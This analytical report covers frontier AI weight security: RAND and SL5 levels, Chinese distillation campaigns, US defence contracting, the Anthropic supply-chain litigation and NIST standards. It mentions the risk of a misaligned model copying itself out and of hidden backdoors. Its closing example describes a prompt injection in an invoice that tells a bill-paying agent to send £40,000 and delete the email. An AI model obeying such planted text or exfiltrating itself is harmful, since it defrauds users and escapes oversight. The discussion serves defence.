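SL3 also leaves several technical routes open to attackers. It requires two independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely, but an intelligence service may know enough undisclosed software flaws to get through both. RAND therefore asks for four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL3 has no defence against someone who picks up signals from the equipment.

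Chips are another weak point. Laboratories encrypt stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them, and an attacker who controls the machine can then read them from memory. Confidential computing deals with this by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed part of the chip that runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next important step, but it wasn't ready for production in 2024, so RAND placed it at SL4.

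Moving up to SL4 would change how everyone at the laboratory works. Staff would leave their phones outside, and any change to the code that handles the weights would wait at least 24 hours so that colleagues could object. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the security review because they depend on so much outside code, so the laboratory would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own. It would also need a security team of about 100 people, up from two dozen, with the power to veto products.

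At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave the isolated network, and engineers could not plug in an outside device even to fix a critical fault. RAND estimated that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop. It concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states.

### Work on the highest level since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to shorten that wait so that laboratories can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. In March 2026 it published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

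The draft covers more than RAND's study did. It aims to protect research secrets as well as weights, and it treats the model itself as a possible threat, since a model that has gone wrong might try to copy itself out of the system. The March version has no measures aimed specifically at that danger, though many of the defences against spies would also help against it.

Under the draft, the laboratory does all its sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit in still more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building. Physical limits on the outgoing connection would slow a thief even if every other defence failed. Anything too large for that connection has to travel on encrypted storage devices. This could be a serious problem for companies that train one model across distant data centres, which exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues admit that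 their rules may make such training impossible, and they ask for ideas.

They focus on buildings and chips because those take years to change. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection still depends on the computer's main processor, so an attacker who breaks the processor's security may get at the weights too. Commercial chip makers also don't promise to resist physical attacks. Newer hardware offers more protection, and VentureBeat reports that Nvidia now designs confidential computing into every component of its rack systems, but these protections are hard to use. In a survey that VentureBeat cites, 84% of respondents had trouble with attestation, the step in which a chip proves that it is running approved code.

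RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about the narrower task of securing a data centre that only runs finished models. It says a developer could build one to SL5 now with proven technology, using devices that let data flow in only one direction. The centre's software would be fixed and its connections limited. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would suit an intelligence agency better than a company that updates its model every few weeks.

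The scale is also starting to appear in official work. IAPS had complained that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft published in July, examines the threats to these centres and gaps in their security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft carries out an instruction in the AI Action Plan and makes basic recommendations. NIST (2026) also held a workshop in July with talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a data-centre framework from CAISI. None of this work requires private laboratories to reach a particular level.

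RAND's 2024 study treated a large stock of unknown software flaws as something that mainly states would have, but in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If a criminal gang can now do what only an intelligence service could do in 2024, a laboratory that met SL3 then may no longer be safe from the attackers SL3 was meant to stop. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the top level.

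### What laboratories say and what outsiders can check

Laboratories publish little about how well they protect their weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which is closer to SL3 than to SL4. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have also published a paper on using confidential computing to protect both customers' data and the model. The paper describes what a secure system would need but does not show that Anthropic's own systems work that way.

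The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind. Their involvement suggests that the laboratories take state attackers seriously, but the draft says that the people it thanks do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but noted that nobody had stated this publicly. A report from the same year, described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, concluded that neither the laboratories nor existing data centres could stop a state from stealing weights. It also warned that China makes many of the generators and transformers that data centres need and could delay spare parts after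 an attack.

Both assessments date from 2025, and laboratories may have improved a good deal since then. Laboratories have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret, but they could still let an outside team try to steal the weights and then publish the level they had tested against. RAND recommended advanced outside testing of this kind in 2024 as an urgent priority. Unless laboratories publish such results, customers and governments mostly have to rely on the laboratories' own claims about their security.

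### Distillation by Chinese laboratories

American officials have spoken much more openly about distillation than about stolen weights. On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent agencies a memo accusing groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

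Anthropic had made a more detailed allegation, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer might easily reach, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop them. To catch a campaign like this, a company has to compare accounts and look for the same kinds of questions coming from many of them, as RAND had advised in 2024.

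On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named. MeriTalk reported that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

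Developers often use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the agencies accept it as a legitimate research technique in their advisory, but object to companies systematically extracting restricted capabilities to train competing models.

The published figures count questions and answers, so they don't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result, and those companies also have capable researchers. Anthropic argues that a distilled copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The weak safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit that argument but don't prove that distillation was the cause.

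The government's response has been fairly weak. Kratsios promised to share information about distillation attacks and help companies coordinate their defences. Lawfare welcomed the speed of the response but found the specific actions underwhelming. Companies can take their own measures, such as checking customers' identities and closing suspicious accounts. Honest customers lose some privacy and convenience as a result, and a determined rival can open new accounts through other people.

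### The NSA's help and what it may cost

Trump's June memorandum told security agencies to help willing companies guard their frontier models. On 8 December the NSA said it was working with AI laboratories against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The government can offer help that companies can't easily buy, such as warnings based on intercepted messages. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five tiers of staff vetting as the strongest vetting a private company can manage, but doubt it would be enough against a top-priority operation without government help.

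The NSA made its statement in the middle of a row about cryptography. AI had begun finding weaknesses in encryption, and the agency had called for organisations to upgrade quickly. Lotz reports that NSA officials were also worried that China could steal the research and use it to break codes. Reuters then reported that the agency was considering new rules, which The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) summarises:

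- researchers would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work that uses AI
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking results
- commercial users of AI would be less able to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms

Reuters also reported that laboratories had paused their cryptography research under pressure from the NSA. The agency replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". However, it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow the research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

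The first-look rule would create a conflict between the NSA's two jobs, protecting American systems and spying on foreign ones, because a newly discovered flaw in an encryption method helps with both. If the agency saw the flaw first, it might be tempted to delay the warning while it used the flaw against others, which would leave banks and hospitals that relied on the same method exposed.

The clearance rule would affect foreign staff most. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, so a laboratory might have to take some of its best cryptographers off the work. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models had raised the same problem.

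Companies may also resist the supervision that comes with government help. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says some may not want the oversight that traditional defence companies accept. Defence suppliers accept it partly because the government is their main customer, so AI companies that sell mostly to the public have less reason to accept it.

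### How much protection is worth the cost?

The case for government-grade security starts with the harm a theft could do to the public. A company whose weights are stolen loses a product, but the thief could also use the model to attack power stations. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security, and competition makes this worse, because a laboratory that slows down to secure its model risks falling behind one that doesn't. Thiergart and colleagues add that the most valuable future models may be ones that automate AI research inside the laboratory. A state that stole one could use it to build the next generation itself.

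But the advantage that secrecy protects may not last long. In the British institute's cyber tests, open-weight models were months behind the best closed ones. If that continued, a thief who stole today's model would have its abilities less than a year before open-weight models matched them, and it would make little sense to spend years building defences for it. However, the gap may have widened with Mythos and its rivals, and even a few months can matter if defenders need them to repair their systems. RAND accepts that the right level of security depends partly on whether others can already get the same abilities elsewhere.

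Strict security can also hinder safety research. Many common tools for debugging a model or studying its inner workings need to read the full weights, so they break RAND's rules even at SL3. Researchers could still use them on an isolated network, but only 50 people would have access to it. Academics and other outsiders, who might notice problems the company has missed, would find it even harder to get access.

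Even government-grade security can fail. RAND notes that several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in protection. SL5 would make theft much harder and more expensive, but not impossible.

A laboratory does not have to choose the highest level for every model today, but it should decide early about the parts that take longest, because it cannot rebuild a data centre or redesign a chip in the weeks after discovering that a new model is dangerous. The task force's plan to prepare now and switch on SL5 within six months therefore seems sensible. It delays most of the disruption to daily work, though somebody still has to pay for buildings and hardware that the laboratory may never fully need.

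## Security requirements in defence contracts

No American law requires an AI laboratory to protect its model weights to a particular level, but a defence ministry can require this of its suppliers, because a company that wants the contract has to accept the terms. In the United States, Congress first passes a statute that sets out what the Department of War must require. The department turns the statute into a rule in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its addition to the government's general purchasing rules. Its buyers then put a standard clause in each contract binding the supplier to the rule. A company that fails a compliance check can lose the contract or never get it.

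By December 2026, only the statute was clearly in place for AI security specifically. The department's general cybersecurity rules already apply to AI suppliers, but they do not cover the issue behind its most serious dispute with one of those suppliers.

### What Congress required in the 2026 defence act

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security, one for the department and one for its suppliers.

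U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) sets out the department's own duties. It gave the Secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a single policy for securing AI across the department. The policy must cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering, data leaks, model extraction, attacks through suppliers, and serialization attacks, in which malicious code hidden in a model file runs when a user loads the file. The department must also train staff in these threats and have standards for testing, auditing and monitoring its systems.

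The section also required a report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on how well the department's practices work and where the gaps are. The report must assess the risks from both authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from companies based in "foreign countries of concern". Unauthorised software is a risk because an officer who pastes a planning document into a free chatbot bypasses the official system's controls.

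U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI, covering insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, theft and incident reporting. The Secretary must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make suppliers follow the framework. The framework applies to any company whose agreement with the department involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting an AI system that the department has acquired.

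The rules define an AI system broadly, to include the model's weights, source code and training data, the methods used to develop it, and the software used to check whether it can be trusted. They could therefore apply to the laboratory that trained the model as well as to the servers that the armed forces use. But they cover only AI that the department has acquired, so they would exclude a laboratory's unreleased next model, even though a foreign intelligence service would probably want that model more. A laboratory that sells only through another contractor might also have no agreement with the department, in which case the duties would apply to it only if the contractor passed them on.

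The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems and must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. This is close to the protection required at RAND's highest security level. Strict security slows AI development, and Congress also told the Secretary to weigh that slowdown against the benefits of better security.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for an update to Congress, which was due by 16 June 2026. The department-wide policy, the August report and the June update do not appear to be public, and there is no sign of a draft DFARS clause. The department had to send the report and the update to congressional committees but did not have to publish them, so it may have met those deadlines without outsiders knowing. Outsiders would be more likely to know about a new clause, because the department normally publishes such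 rules for comment.

The next year's act was still unsettled on 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that day, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House had published its own version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for tools that automatically check how well the data in AI systems is protected. Testing such tools would be a much smaller step than writing the framework Congress has already ordered.

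### How suppliers prove their security now

Congress required the department to build the AI framework by extending existing schemes "to the maximum extent feasible". These include Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect the government's information. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) states the requirement a little more strictly, telling contractors that the department has to put the framework into both the DFARS and CMMC.

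The department introduced CMMC because contractors had been promising to follow its security rules without anyone checking. The scheme has three levels:

| Level | Information the supplier holds | What it must meet | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic requirements | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 requirements from a NIST publication | The supplier or an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
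| 3 | Sensitive information that attracts the most capable attackers | 24 further requirements | The department's own assessors, every three years |

Suppose a firm of 40 people trains a model on maintenance records to predict when helicopter gearboxes will fail. If the records are sensitive, the department will probably require Level 2. The firm must show an assessor that it controls who can log in, encrypts the records, keeps logs and has a plan for breaches. The result goes into a government database, which the buyer checks before awarding the contract. A senior executive must confirm every year that the firm still complies, and a false statement can lead to a fraud case. Under the schedule set in 2025, outside assessments were to become a normal condition of Level 2 contracts from November 2026.

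The 110 requirements protect the confidentiality of the records, but none is specific to AI models. The firm could therefore pass with a model that someone had poisoned, or one from which a user could extract the records used to train it. The framework under section 1513 would have to fill that gap, perhaps with the control overlays that NIST is writing for AI systems.

CMMC does not cover classified work, which requires a company to satisfy several other bodies. Anthropic's experience is unusually well documented because it ended in court. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out what the company had to prove.

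The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, approved Claude at the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified information. A month later the department's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

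The department used a version of Claude called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Cloud providers and the department tested each new model before approving it for use. They gave it prompts like those expected in real work and compared its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic answered questions but did not run or supervise the tests. After delivery, the company could not see the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off.

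The records the department gave the court show no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk before 2 March 2026. By then the two sides had been arguing about contract terms for months.

### The terms that Anthropic refused

Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These prohibitions were only contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

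In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

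Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that made boots for the army from using Claude to answer its customers' e-mails.

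The formal designation followed in letters dated 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes, according to its brief to one of the courts (Anthropic, 2026).

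### The case for each side

The department relied mainly on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who now also helps lead the president's AI task force. Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could alter Claude's behaviour during a war. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael later added that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits, but that officials would have had to call the company in real time to get one.

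The department's stronger argument is that elected governments should decide how their armed forces use AI because they, unlike suppliers, answer for how those forces fight. After Anthropic won in the district court, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank allied with the administration, objected that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Commanders who plan an operation around a model need to know beforehand that they can use it.

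Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to use a model only in lawful ways protects Americans less than it appears to, because a government could lawfully assemble scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life.

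The company also said that it had never tried to block a particular operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael cited, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department unhappy with a product can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

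### Two statutes and two rulings

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may, among other things, manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
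| Ruling | Set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

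The department's actions counted against it because Lin thought their timing did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, while the case was still running, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

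The department also changed its explanation. Michael's first statement to the court, on 17 March, warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference left between Claude and those models was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

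In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the second designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found the designation lawful. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the judges read "manipulate" to include changes made openly and with good intentions. They accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use an old version forever. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

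Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the statute covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because it lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

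The majority was right that new versions matter. Lin faulted the department for not explaining why its tests would miss a harmful change. A reasonable explanation is that ordinary testing may not find a backdoor, because the testers do not know what triggers it. But that is true of every supplier's models, including those of whichever company replaces Anthropic. The evidence against Anthropic in particular shows that it stated its limits before signing, which gave the department time to choose another supplier, whereas a saboteur would have accepted the terms.

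The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so both rulings can stand. The department can therefore keep removing Claude and can stop contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's unrelated business with those contractors. Anthropic told Lin that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

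Both cases may continue. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is a small number to generalise from.

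### What OpenAI accepted

The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government took action against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. He said the department already reflected both principles in law and policy. OpenAI would also build technical safeguards and run its models only on cloud networks.

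These limits sound much like Anthropic's, but OpenAI accepted the department's "all lawful purposes" wording and relied heavily on existing law to define what the department may not do. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would still apply if the law allowed the use or later changed. OpenAI's safeguards could be more useful in one respect, because a technical control can stop a request, whereas Anthropic's policy could only make it a breach of contract. Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

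Outsiders cannot settle that argument without seeing the full contract and some evidence of how the safeguards work on classified networks. Other suppliers have less room to negotiate than OpenAI had because Hegseth's January instruction covers every AI services contract. Trump's June memorandum further reduces that room by prohibiting the disabling or altering of military AI without approval.

### Keeping Chinese models out

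In Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act, Congress banned Chinese AI made by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. The Department of War must remove this AI from its systems, and contractors may not use it in their work for the department.

The ban addresses two risks. If a contractor uses DeepSeek's own app, its questions go to servers that the Chinese government may be able to access. If the contractor runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines, no data has to leave them, but the model may still contain a backdoor or give subtly bad answers on some subjects. Better network security addresses only the first risk.

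On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called for a much wider ban, which would bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. As The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they found that American companies large and small, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor, are adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs want to build up American open models as a replacement, and warn that removing the Chinese ones later would take years.

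That warning is a good reason to act early, but a wide ban would be hard to enforce. A programmer at a defence contractor may use a coding assistant without knowing which model it was built on, and the assistant's maker may have retrained a Chinese model so heavily that it behaves differently. A contract clause would have to specify whether a retrained model still counts as Chinese. The department would then need suppliers to disclose the origin of every model in their products, including models they buy from other companies.

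The burden on contractors also depends on the alternatives. If the best open-weight models are Chinese, a small contractor barred from using them must use a weaker model or pay for a closed American service. That may be justified for a company that writes software for weapons. It is harder to justify for one that uses a downloaded model for low-risk work such as translating canteen menus, but a rule that covered all federal contract work would treat both companies alike.

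### British and NATO rules

In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive for people in the ministry and the armed forces who develop, buy or use AI. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. Defence organisations must name a senior officer responsible for their AI. Project teams assess ethical risks as well as safety and security, and projects with more serious risks need approval from someone more senior.

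"Dependable" is broader than "secure". A British team buying the gearbox model would have to ask how often it is wrong, whether mechanics understand its warnings and who is responsible if they ignore one, none of which CMMC covers. The directive does not bind the supplier directly, so the team has to write what it needs, such as test results or details of the training data, into the contract. Otherwise, the ministry may have no right to the evidence its own rules require.

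For ordinary cybersecurity, Britain has a closer counterpart to CMMC in DEFCON 658, a standard contract condition. It requires suppliers to protect the ministry's information according to how risky the contract is. Like CMMC, it was written for computer systems in general.

NATO has less power over suppliers than its members do, because they do most of the buying. In 2021 the members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A year later NATO set up a review board and asked it to develop a certification standard based on the principles.

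NATO can set binding terms when it buys something for its own headquarters, as it did in 2025 with a version of Maven. This system, from the American company Palantir, uses AI to help commanders analyse military data. Each member decides how to turn the principles into contract terms for its own forces. A company that sells the same model to several allies may therefore have to prove to each of them separately that the model is secure.

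## How US technical standards for AI security are written

In the United States, NIST usually writes the security standards that contracts require suppliers to meet, including the 110 general requirements behind the Pentagon's Level 2 certification. It is now writing guidance specifically for AI, with help from the companies that would use it, but the two main documents were still unfinished in December 2026.

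### How NIST drafts with industry

Congress gave NIST the job of researching measurement, sharing technical information and developing best practices. NIST cannot order companies to do anything, so it relies on them to explain how their systems work and later to follow its advice.

A project often starts with a request for information, a list of questions published in the Federal Register. CAISI issued NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January and gave people two months to reply. NIST promised to post all relevant replies online unedited, so a start-up could read what Google had asked for. By contrast, the White House's framework for testing models was still secret in October.

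The next step is usually a concept paper, which describes the document NIST wants to write. Staff discuss the idea at workshops. For the control overlays, they also opened a channel on the chat service Slack so that outsiders could comment between drafts, as NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced in 2025. NIST then publishes a draft and sets a period for comments. In some drafts, it also asks companies to declare any patents that people might need to use to follow the text. NIST revises the draft, sometimes more than once, and publishes a final version.

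Not every document goes through every step. The Cyber AI Profile began with a concept paper in February 2025, followed by a workshop in April and a series of meetings that summer. ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning* (2025) reports that more than 6,500 people in the profile's "community of interest" contributed, though the figure does not show how many did more than attend a meeting.

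### How a voluntary text becomes binding

No law requires companies to follow a NIST text, but they may find it hard to ignore. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) argue that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". Government buyers copy them into contracts, as the Pentagon did with the 110 requirements. Insurers may ask whether an applicant follows them before setting a price. If a company's AI agent sends a client's money to a fraudster, the client can sue for negligence, and the court may treat NIST's advice as the measure of reasonable care.

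The law firm Pillsbury (2026) tells banks that NIST's standards for AI agents may come to influence bank supervision. Although the standards are optional, an examiner could ask why a bank's agent lacks a safeguard that NIST recommends, which gives banks a reason to follow them.

The argument about procurement has a clear precedent, but the one about insurers and courts is a prediction. All of these routes work better with a final text, because a buyer or judge cannot easily hold anyone to wording that may soon change.

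### The main documents and where they stand

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a general catalogue of security controls, which are measures such as limiting who can log in or keeping backups. Federal agencies have to choose controls from it for their systems. A control overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. For example, an overlay can explain how the catalogue's rules about what users may do apply to an AI agent.

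NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five uses that the overlays will cover:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI models

The most detailed text so far is an outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. It covers two cases, predicting when machines need maintenance and screening job applicants. NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in the catalogue. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, and adapts its advice to AI.

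The outline sets out 11 controls in detail and lists 48 more that NIST might include. All 11 keep the catalogue's requirements as they are. One suggests when to scan for flaws, such as after a significant change to the model, and the other ten only add explanation. Organisations that already use the catalogue could therefore adopt the overlay easily, but an auditor would find few new requirements to check.

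The Cyber AI Profile, published as NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is meant more for managers. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The Framework lists results that an organisation should achieve, such as knowing what systems it has and noticing attacks on them. The Profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and withstanding attacks carried out with AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* mentions that the systems to secure include those that balance the load on power grids. A grid operator's managers could use the Profile to decide what needs protection, and its engineers could use an overlay to work out how to protect it.

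CAISI's work on agents is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and research into how to verify an agent's identity. It also aims at "cementing U.S. dominance", so it serves trade policy as well as security.

| Document | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
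|---|---|---|
| Control overlays | Help engineers choose and apply controls for AI | Outline of one overlay from January; no full public draft listed on 20 October |
| Cyber AI Profile | Helps organisations manage AI-related cyber risk | Preliminary draft from December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments |
| Agent identity and authorization | Deals with how agents identify themselves and get permissions | Concept paper, with comments due by 2 April; blog series under way |
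| New edition of the attack taxonomy | Gives attacks common names and now focuses on agents | Draft from 9 November; comments due by 18 December |

### An agent that reads e-mail and pays bills

NIST plans to publish the overlay for AI agents last, but its January outline already applies some access rules to them. The controls in that outline give a reasonable idea of what a company would have to do.

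Suppose a building firm has an AI agent that reads the accounts inbox, matches invoices to orders and pays suppliers. An attacker sends an invoice with an instruction, written in white text, to pay £40,000 into a new account and delete the e-mail.

The outline's control on least privilege (AC-06) gives people and software only the access they need for their work, and suggests that software should have its own identity rather than a shared one. The firm would therefore give the agent its own account, which could pay approved suppliers up to a fixed limit but could not add a supplier, change bank details or delete e-mail. The bank's software would refuse the £40,000 payment even if the attacker had completely fooled the agent. But the control does not stop an attacker who has broken into a real supplier's e-mail and persuades the agent to pay the same invoice twice. The second payment would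 go to an approved account, perhaps within the limit, and the firm would have to recover the money.

Under the outline's control on unauthorised commands (SI-03(08)), software would check incoming data for system commands. NIST is also considering a control that would accept input only from trusted sources and in approved formats. Together, the two controls could remove the white text, block unknown senders and reject an attachment that contains a program.

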